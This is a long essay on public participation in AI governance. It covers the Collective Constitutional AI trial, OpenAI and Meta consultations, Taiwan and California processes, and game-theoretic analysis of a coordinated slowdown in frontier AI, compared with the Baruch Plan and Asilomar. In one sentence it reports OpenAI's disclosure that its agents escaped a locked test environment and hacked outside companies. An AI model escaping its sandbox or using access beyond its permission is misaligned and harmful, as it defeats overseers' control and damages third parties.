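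For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they thought a constitution could not achieve, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity.

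They did not simply keep the statements with the most votes. Software divided the participants into two groups with similar opinions and gave each statement a score:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose two thirds of participants are in group A and the rest are in group B. If everyone in group A likes a rule but only 60 percent of group B does, the rule has 87 percent support overall, but it scores 0.60 and is excluded because the cut-off is about 0.72. A rule that 86 percent of each group likes scores 0.74 and is included.

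*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly answers this, because the larger group can't impose a rule that the smaller one dislikes. But it protects only the groups that the software finds. A rule can still score 0.90 if one person in twenty rejects it and those people are spread evenly across both groups, even if it affects them most.

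The researchers then trained one model on the public's constitution and an otherwise identical one on Anthropic's. The two documents shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. The two models did about equally well on tests of mathematics and language, and people who talked to both found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public's model was less biased on all nine social dimensions tested, including disability. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

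Public rules did not make the model worse, though this was a real worry in 2023. Whether the model did what the public wanted is less certain. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether it followed its constitution, and they let it choose between conflicting principles.

Anthropic and its partner set the question, inviting participants to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Nobody asked participants whether to build the chatbot, and Anthropic had not promised to use the result in a product. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* (2024) says that Anthropic based its next version of Claude on the public's constitution, but *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) says only that Anthropic used one clause to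 train a model it released. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* notes that in January 2026 Anthropic published a new 79-page constitution, which the company describes as a statement of its own intentions for Claude.

### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI started in 2023 by giving ten outside teams $100,000 each to test "democratic inputs to AI", from online discussions to new ways of combining votes. OpenAI chose the subject and did not commit to acting on any team's results.

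In 2025 OpenAI asked the public about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The two rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time and differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

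The 80 percent agreement is less impressive than it sounds. OpenAI probably compared the answers two at a time, in which case random rankings would have agreed half the time. OpenAI acknowledges that it had previously trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so the model may have interpreted the Spec in a way people would like. And participants saw only examples that OpenAI had selected, not the whole Spec.

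Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed some and rejected others. The reviewers had a reasonable argument for not adopting every change. Someone who ranks answers to a single political question isn't thinking about what would happen if millions of people received tailored political messages. But OpenAI did not raise that concern with the participants and ask them again, or check the final proposals with them.

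Meta has held community forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In a 2023 forum, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States read briefing material, discussed chatbots in small online groups and questioned experts. Majorities in all four countries thought it acceptable for chatbots to remember past conversations and behave like people if users knew about it. Meta chose the questions and was free to ignore the answers. The participants had more chance to think than OpenAI's did. But their answers would have suited Meta, so they don't show whether it would accept unwelcome ones.

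### Taiwan and California

Governments have run similar trials. Taiwan's digital ministry worked with the Collective Intelligence Project in 2023 on an assembly about generative AI. In March 2024 it consulted the public about fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate famous people. The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers, and about 450 of the volunteers spent a day online discussing possible remedies. They strongly supported making platforms verify their advertisers and share responsibility for the damage. In July parliament passed a law along these lines.

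The ministry chose the question and did not have to accept the assembly's answer. It was already looking for a remedy, so the assembly may have made the law easier to pass without changing much of it. Still, only four months passed between discussion and legislation, which shows that public deliberation does not always cause long delays.

California opened its own programme, Engaged California, to every resident in May 2026. People first answered questions online about AI and work, and the state planned to then choose a smaller group, resembling the workforce, for live discussions (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026). More than 2,700 people took part (Engaged California, *What we heard*). They most wanted the state to hold companies responsible for harm, protect people and the environment from AI's demand for resources,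 and set rules for safe use (*Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities*, 2026).

The state says these views will help guide its policy. That is hard to check, because California already had laws on AI safety and the governor could cite the report for almost any new one. The California Legislature's analysis of a bill on the programme describes a useful remedy, which would require officials to report who took part in each deliberation, what they recommended and, later, what became of the recommendations.

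### How much power changed hands

Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale for comparing such exercises, the Democracy Levels, modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. At L0 a company or government decides alone. At L1 it asks the public for advice and interprets the answer as it likes. At L2 the public process produces a finished rule, which takes effect unless the company or government changes or vetoes it under a procedure fixed beforehand. At L3 it cannot veto a decision that is feasible and within the agreed subject. At L4 it also loses control of the timing, because a specified event, such as the release of a new model, automatically starts a binding process. At L5 democratic institutions decide for themselves when and how to use such processes.

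They place Anthropic's trial and Meta's forums at L1. The table applies their definitions to the other cases.

| Process | Who set the question | Was the answer binding? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, 1976 | City council | No, but the council adopted it | L1 |
| Zwentendorf, 1978 | Parliament | Yes | L3 |
| Danish conferences, from 1987 | Board chose the topic, panel the questions | No | L1 |
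| "GM Nation?", 2003 | Government and steering board | No | L1 |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic and its partner | No | L1 |
| Meta's forums, from 2022 | Meta | No | L1 |
| Taiwan, 2023–24 | Digital ministry | No | L1 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI | No | L1 |
| California, 2026 | State government | No | L1 |

OpenAI's grants arguably belong at L0, since they tested methods and did not inform any particular decision.

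The level measures only formal power. The Cambridge board and "GM Nation?" are both at L1, although the board's advice became law within weeks and the debate had little visible effect. A high level does not guarantee a good process. Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts, is at L4 because it makes binding decisions about individual posts, but it was not designed to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess quality separately. Their criteria include whether participants resemble the population and know enough, and whether a company can legally bind itself to the result.

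They think the case for handing over a decision is strongest when it affects outsiders, when those people can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost of consulting them. Decisions about how fast to develop the most capable AI clearly meet all three conditions. The companies have mostly consulted the public on questions such as how a chatbot should answer a question about the moon landing, which hardly meet the conditions, since users can choose another chatbot.

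### Choices inside the development process

Developers make many decisions before anyone writes a constitution. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, list the points at which the people affected could have a say. The first is the decision whether to build a system for a given purpose. Developers then choose and label the data, select a model architecture, and decide what to reward in training. People can also influence how the system behaves in use.

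Bachmann and colleagues treat each of these as a problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's conflicting preferences. Different decisions need different voting rules. If labels have a correct answer, developers can combine many people's judgements to find it, as in Condorcet's theorem. Choosing a set of principles is more like electing a committee. Suppose 60 percent of people want one list of ten principles and 40 percent want a completely different list. If everyone votes for the principles they like and the ten most popular win, the majority gets all ten. A proportional rule would give the majority six and the minority four.

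This fits the question of technological paths better than the company trials do, because it covers both whether to go ahead and which architecture to choose. Few members of the public could choose between a transformer and a world model, but they may care about properties that depend on the choice, such as how well people can explain a system's decisions or how much electricity it uses. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that specialised groups could represent the public on such matters.

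The framework has not been tested, and its authors do not propose particular institutions. They recognise the serious difficulty that somebody has to decide how much weight each group's preferences get. They want that decision to be democratic too, perhaps through a council with expert advisers, but somebody would then have to choose the council.

### The citizens' track at the United Nations

A coalition of research institutes and campaign groups wants public deliberation to become a regular part of international talks on AI. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 2,000 participants from different regions and sectors (Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier, 2026, *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas*). On the opening day, the coalition published its white paper on a "citizens' track".

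The track would have three parts, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). International bodies would seek the public's views, communities would hold their own assemblies, and "docking points" would connect the two by setting aside time for diplomats to hear and respond to the conclusions of assemblies around the world. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies also asks funders to pay for local assemblies and cross-border deliberation, and names the 2027 AI summit in Geneva as the next opportunity.

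Local assemblies could bring in people who never answer an AI company's survey, including many in countries with little influence over AI. But their reports would be hard to combine. If fifty assemblies discuss different questions with different briefing material, whoever summarises their reports for the diplomats will have a lot of influence.

Davies says the evidence is clear that participation can work in technical, high-stakes global discussions. The older national cases support the claim about technical discussions, since laypeople in Cambridge and Denmark did understand technical questions, but they provide little evidence about whether diplomats would act on the answers. A docking point obliges leaders to listen and reply, which is still L1. The campaign was at an early stage in the autumn of 2026. The Citizens' Track on AI was holding workshops that September to design a toolkit for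 community assemblies.

### Consultation without power

Critics of public participation have long complained that it lets officials look democratic without giving up any power. In 1969 the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein described a ladder of participation and put consultation on one of its middle rungs, among the forms of "tokenism". She argued that people who are consulted can speak but cannot make sure that anyone acts on what they say.

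The AI trials fit that description. In each one, the organisation with the power chose the topic and decided afterwards what to do with the answers. A company can also benefit from the publicity even if it changes nothing. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in such methods "to help keep humanity in control" of how AI is used and how it behaves. That is a large claim, because OpenAI's own reviewers make the final decisions in the process.

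Organisers mostly accept the criticism but think the trials are a necessary start. The Collective Intelligence Project writes that democracy involves more than public input. Ovadya and colleagues argue that institutions need practice, and that taking on too much at once can backfire. If participants are badly informed or unrepresentative, a binding vote only commits the company to a bad decision. They also hope the scale will help outsiders notice when a company claims to be more democratic than it is.

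This was a good answer in 2023, when nobody knew whether a publicly written constitution would produce a usable model. It is weaker now that the first experiments have worked and the companies' later ones have stayed at L1. Moving up a level can be a small change. According to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic's trial could have reached L2 if the company had set rules in advance for accepting or rejecting the public's principles. A developer could do that for a few questions about model behaviour, where a mistake is easy to reverse, and keep its veto over anything dangerous.

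### What polls measure

Polls reach more typical people than most consultations do, and in 2026 they showed that many Americans want AI to slow down. In October the polling centre AP-NORC published *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, which found that 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties' supporters, held that view, while only 8 percent said AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, so the result does not depend on one pollster's wording.

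But people who answer "too fast" may want different policies, such as a worldwide pause, stricter testing, or just fewer new data centres nearby. Frazier (2026) similarly argues in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indicators of how people would judge particular proposals. Respondents also don't have to accept the downsides of their answer. Some of the 64 percent might change their minds if slowing down meant waiting longer for new medicines, and others might become more certain if they learned more about the risks.

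A larger sample doesn't solve this. A random poll of 1,000 people is usually accurate to within about 3 percentage points. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025, which would reduce the error from random sampling to about half a point, but the survey still measured what people thought before studying the subject. In a deliberative poll, the method behind Meta's forums, organisers ask the same questions before and after participants read about the subject, discuss it and question experts. The second set of answers estimates what the public would think if it had time to do the same.

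That estimate depends on the briefing, so a company that writes the material or picks the experts can influence the result without breaking any rule. Ordinary polls are also better evidence of what voters will support at the next election, since most voters will not have attended an assembly. A government should use a poll to find out whether a slowdown would be popular, and something closer to an assembly to find out which kind of slowdown informed people would accept. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wants a global assembly to decide the pace.

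### Quality, representativeness, speed and effect

Laypeople have generally handled technical issues well when they had weeks to study them and could question experts who disagreed. It is harder to say whether their decisions were good. The Cambridge board was right that recombinant DNA research could proceed safely, but nobody can know how Austria would have fared if the Zwentendorf reactor had operated. A fair test would compare citizens' panels with expert committees on a large number of technological decisions, and no one has done this.

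Most of these processes represented the public only roughly. A random panel of 14 has a 23 percent chance of including nobody who holds a view shared by a tenth of the population. For a random panel of 100, the chance is almost zero. Danish panels were small and consisted of volunteers. California's 2,700 participants also volunteered, so they may be less typical of the public than the 450 people recruited by random invitation in Taiwan, although those people also had to respond to take part. Anthropic and OpenAI each consulted about 1,000 people. Anthropic's participants roughly matched American adults on a few characteristics, while OpenAI admits that requiring participants to read English biased its sample. Participants did not deliberate together in either trial.

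Speed depended more on the organisers' preparation and the politicians' interest than on the participants. Taiwan's assembly took a day, and the public part of "GM Nation?" took six weeks. Ovadya and colleagues accept that democratic processes can be slow but say they don't have to be. Even the seven months in Cambridge would be tolerable for deciding about a new type of AI system, though not for approving every new version of a chatbot.

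Public decision processes had the clearest effects where an authority with legal power had stopped the technology before the public gave its answer, as with Harvard's experiments and Austria's reactor. In the AI trials, developers kept training and selling models throughout, so they lost nothing by postponing or rejecting what people proposed. However, a legal halt applies only within the authority's jurisdiction. Harvard's scientists could have moved their experiments to a town without such rules, and several of Austria's neighbours kept running reactors.

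## Whether a collective decision could bind rival companies and states

Cambridge could halt Harvard's DNA experiments because Harvard was in the city. No public body has similar power over every company and government able to build advanced AI, so a worldwide decision to slow down would last only if rivals kept to it. Each rival's choice would depend largely on what it expected to gain by racing.

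### Two games

Suppose developers A and B can each hold back or race. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Two rival developers, A and B, face a prisoner's dilemma when each must choose whether to race or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so they end up with 2 each when they could have had 4. Promises alone don't help, because each developer would gain by breaking its promise. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied this game to AI companies.

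But the table leaves out the danger. Suppose that if anyone races, there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster that lowers everyone's payoff by 20. Every expected payoff then falls by 2, except those where everyone holds back.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | −2, 3 |
| A races | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

A now does better by holding back if B does too, and by racing if B races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A party of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and be certain of catching a hare, which is a smaller meal. Every hunter would rather share the stag, and leaves only out of fear that someone else will leave first.

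If d is the chance of disaster, A should hold back when the probability that B will hold back is greater than

2/(1 + 20d)

With a 10 percent chance of disaster, A has to be at least 67 percent confident that B will cooperate. With a 20 percent chance, 40 percent confidence is enough. Below a 5 percent chance, no amount of trust is enough, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Two governments that disagree only about the danger could therefore be playing different games.

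Trust is harder to sustain in a larger group. If five companies are racing and a single defector would spoil the slowdown, each company has to trust all four of the others. If each of those four is 90 percent likely to hold back, the chance that all of them will is 66 percent, just short of what the example requires. At 95 percent each, the chance is 81 percent. With twenty companies, it is only 38 percent, even if each of the other nineteen is 95 percent likely to hold back.

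Inspection can help in either game. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose B discovers A's cheating in time to start racing too, so that A gets 2 instead of 5. If the chance of discovery is above one third, A expects less from cheating than the 4 it would get by holding back. B punishes the cheating itself, so no world government is needed to do it. But this works only if B finds out quickly, because a few months of secret progress could give A a lead that B can never close.

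### From the July letter to the November plan

The calls for restraint in 2026 followed alarming events. Axios reports that on 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. A week later, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) later counted 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist.

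Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the request as a company, saying in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

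On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei argued that companies should now improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that democratic governments and industry manage the pace together, and that the United States seek an understanding with China while keeping its export controls. He immediately committed Anthropic to giving evaluators this access. Sam Altman agreed within hours and made the same pledge for OpenAI, and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right."

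David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, replied that the companies did not need Washington's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). The President rejected a slowdown, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". However, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) cites five polls in which 55 to 77 percent of Americans thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) welcomes regulation but objects to Amodei's leading role in designing it, because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

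As Sacks said, any company could delay its own next model, but in both games a company that holds back alone does worse than one that races alongside its rivals. A joint delay carries a legal risk. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. A law that set the pace would avoid much of the difficulty, because companies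 could follow it without making a deal with each other.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill that month. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the definitions would cover existing systems. By November Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Congress had passed neither by early December.

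The White House preferred voluntary measures. Besides the companies' September commitment, it took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But according to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026), the President said on a visit to China that the United States opposed "anything to control" the technology.

China's statements became more cautious in November. On 3 November, its economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering an AI system's whole life, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language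 on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to a LessWrong post, *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how soon a new model may help build the next, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. He still opposes a general pause, which he thinks is infeasible and likely to let authoritarian states build the most powerful AI first. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei adds that US states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that compliance should not protect a company from being sued.

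Amodei suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successor. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period on its own. Parekh reports that Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Those waiting periods would have very different effects. Suppose the next model would take 120 days to build with the old model's help and 60 days with the new one's. If researchers kept working with the old model during the wait, a 14-day wait would extend the work from 60 days to about 67, a 60-day wait to 90, and a 90-day wait to 105. Anthropic's version is therefore more useful for testing whether such a rule can work than for slowing development.

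Leaders at OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders wanted developers to prove their safety measures before building smarter systems. Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described an unenthusiastic reception outside Anthropic.

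Sacks's objection is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. Audits and resident evaluators would burden a small developer more than a rich one. The waiting period would mainly restrain whoever had the strongest model, since a company without a much better model would not have to wait.

### Landemore and Tang's assembly

Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, published their answer on 23 September. They see a race among American companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. "If we slow down, China wins" is the main argument that American companies and officials use against binding rules. If the two countries stopped racing, the companies would lose their best excuse for opposing such rules.

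Landemore and Tang think both races are stag hunts, because a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. On this view, the racers need assurance that the others are holding back, rather than a world power to force them to slow down. That assurance takes technical verification and a witness whom every side believes.

The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could help verify whether a company is keeping to its pace. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds the evaluators apply, so their reports would not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose that the witness be a worldwide citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments. Its members, who would have no lead of their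 own to protect, would decide what pace is acceptable.

A month earlier, Landemore had described in Noema how to organise a global deliberation. AI chatbots would first consult hundreds of millions of people and produce a draft set of principles within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online. Finally, local and national assemblies would send their conclusions to a global assembly convened by the United Nations, and this assembly could amend or replace the earlier versions.

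Landemore chose chatbots for the first stage because no government can reach so many people at once. But a witness that relies on the companies' own products is not independent of them. Only the later stages could do what the September proposal requires, and she expects those to take years. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a permanent global assembly that was already taking shape, with climate as its first subject, so an organiser could build on existing work.

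### Is the AI race a stag hunt?

The company leaders' agreement in September is weaker evidence for a stag hunt than it looks. In the second table, A gets 3 by racing if B holds back but nothing if both race. A therefore wants B to hold back even if A intends to race, and has reason to say whatever will persuade B. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990.

Costly actions are better evidence. Anthropic delayed its next model before any rival had promised to match it, which a company in a pure prisoner's dilemma would have no reason to do. But the delay may have cost Anthropic little. Parekh notes that its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news.

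Amodei also describes a way to influence rivals without a law. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This probably works well for practices that are easy to adopt, but it is less likely to persuade a rival to give up months of progress. Amodei admits that Anthropic also speeds up the field by being at the front. Mowshowitz thinks the strategy draws other companies into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible, and that this does more harm than good if even the most responsible company is not careful enough.

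The companies may also rate the danger differently. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes Altman's view that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI can offer. If he means recoverable harms, he could still favour a shared slowdown to avoid a catastrophe. But the lower a company puts the chance of catastrophe, the closer its situation is to a prisoner's dilemma.

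The case for a stag hunt is weaker between the United States and China. Someone who believes that whoever wins AI wins everything will value a lead more than a shared slowdown. The Qiushi essay suggests that parts of the Chinese leadership take the danger seriously, but China gives up nothing by publishing an essay, and a country that is behind gains if the leader slows down. The two countries face different payoffs, so the race could be a stag hunt for one and a prisoner's dilemma for the other.

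### What an assembly without enforcement power could add

A public standard would be useful in a stag hunt because "slow down" has no agreed meaning. Anthropic waits 14 days, Amodei wants Congress to require 60 or more, and Sanders wants a ban. If each company follows its own idea of restraint, each may conclude that the others are cheating. An assembly could settle on one figure that everyone can check, and it would not need enforcement powers to do so. A group of experts could do the same, but rivals might suspect the experts of favouring the company or country that employed them.

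An assembly is less suited to establishing facts. Its members could visit a data centre without being able to tell what the chips were computing. Xiyue argues that an assembly can set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency and judge afterwards whether they acted legitimately, but that specialists should diagnose technical incidents. Landemore and Tang's witness would probably do better to choose and supervise the inspectors, then vouch for how they had worked.

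Landemore compares the document she has in mind to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite although no court can enforce it. She concedes that countries violate the Declaration daily. Those who refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or supplies of chips. The threat to withhold chips is more serious, but only the countries that control the supply, chiefly the United States and its allies, could carry it out. China would then see a rival enforcing the rules, which an independent witness was meant to prevent.

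Recruiting an independent Chinese delegation would also be hard. Organisers could hardly hold a free discussion in China without the government's consent, and Americans would discount what the delegates said if the government had chosen or coached them. The Chinese government might also distrust an assembly run mostly by Western universities and foundations.

If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, an assembly's recommendation changes little until a government acts on it. However, evidence of what informed voters would accept might encourage a democratic government to act.

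### The Baruch Plan

The United States tried to prevent an earlier race in 1946, when it alone had the atomic bomb. A group of advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspection by itself would fail, because a plant that made fuel for power stations could also make material for bombs. They proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. A country that wanted a bomb would then have to seize a plant, which would alert other countries.

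Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June. His revisions required punishment for violators and barred members of the Security Council from vetoing it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban the weapon and destroy their stocks within three months, and work out controls later. A UN commission approved the American approach on 30 December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet consent the plan could not go ahead.

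Each side had asked the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm with no means of checking that others had done the same. The Americans also set off two atomic bombs at Bikini in July, during the negotiations.

Better terms might not have helped. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and many historians doubt that he would have accepted any plan that left him without one. The plan's failure fits their view, which makes his situation a prisoner's dilemma, but it also fits a stag hunt in which he would have given up the bomb in return for real security and cooperation failed for lack of trust.

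The same rivals did reach an agreement in 1963, when they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Each could detect such tests from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections inside the Soviet Union.

Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips. That may be prudent, but like Baruch's proposal, it asks a rival to cooperate while behind and leaves the American lead in place.

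### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can multiply inside bacteria. The letter had no legal force, yet nobody is known to have broken the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with precautions that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much American biology, turned these precautions into rules for its grant holders in 1976.

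The pause needed hardly any inspection. Few laboratories could do the work, and many of their leaders knew one another. The scientists gave up only two kinds of experiment for about seven months, so most of their research continued. They also worked for credit, which requires publication. Anyone who cheated would have had to reveal the violation to use the result, much as He Jiankui exposed his own experiment by announcing it.

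Restraint became harder once biologists saw commercial uses. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were competing to clone the gene for insulin, used a carrier molecule that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Collective restraint had no effect on secret government work. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons in 1972 and then built a large hidden programme that used genetic engineering to make them more dangerous.

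### Which of these conditions AI meets

The table compares the two attempts with frontier AI at the end of 2026.

| Condition | Atomic bomb, 1946 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Yes | Yes | Yes, for now |
| Visible activity | Partly | Yes, through publication | Partly |
| Modest loss from delay | No | Yes | Only if the delay is short or shared |
| Trusted inspection | No | Hardly needed | Not between countries |

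A handful of American companies and a few Chinese ones train the most capable models, so the number of parties is still small enough for an agreement. Open-weight models make it harder to keep that number small. According to Willison, Anthropic did not sign an open letter defending such models in the summer of 2026, so the companies that want to slow frontier development disagree about how many people should have access to models slightly less capable than the most advanced ones.

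Frontier training needs data centres full of chips that use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can find these buildings. But from outside, a data centre training a model looks much like one serving customers, and a better training method can't be seen at all. Even the chips are hard to track, as the smuggling scandal Kornbluh mentions suggests. Unlike a biologist in 1974, an AI company can also profit from a model it never reveals, by using it to build the next one. Inspectors would have to work inside the company to detect this.

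The loss from delay depends on whether rivals also wait. In the earlier example, a 90-day waiting period adds 45 days to each generation of models. If only American companies waited and Chinese companies were six months behind, the Chinese companies would catch up after about four generations. If both waited, neither would lose ground, but patients and customers would still get the benefits later. Biologists in 1974 also had no investors to satisfy, whereas Anthropic reached a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it went public, according to Kornbluh.

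Within the United States, inspection and enforcement depend mainly on political will. Congress could bind Anthropic and OpenAI much as Cambridge bound Harvard, and Anthropic has already begun working with resident evaluators. The United States and China have only the hotline, which depends on each government to report its own incidents. Inspection is the condition AI most clearly lacks, but governments could start on it before they agree to slow down. They could develop ways to verify what a data centre is doing without copying the model inside, and test them first at home. If those methods worked, each government could check whether the other was slowing down instead of relying on its word.
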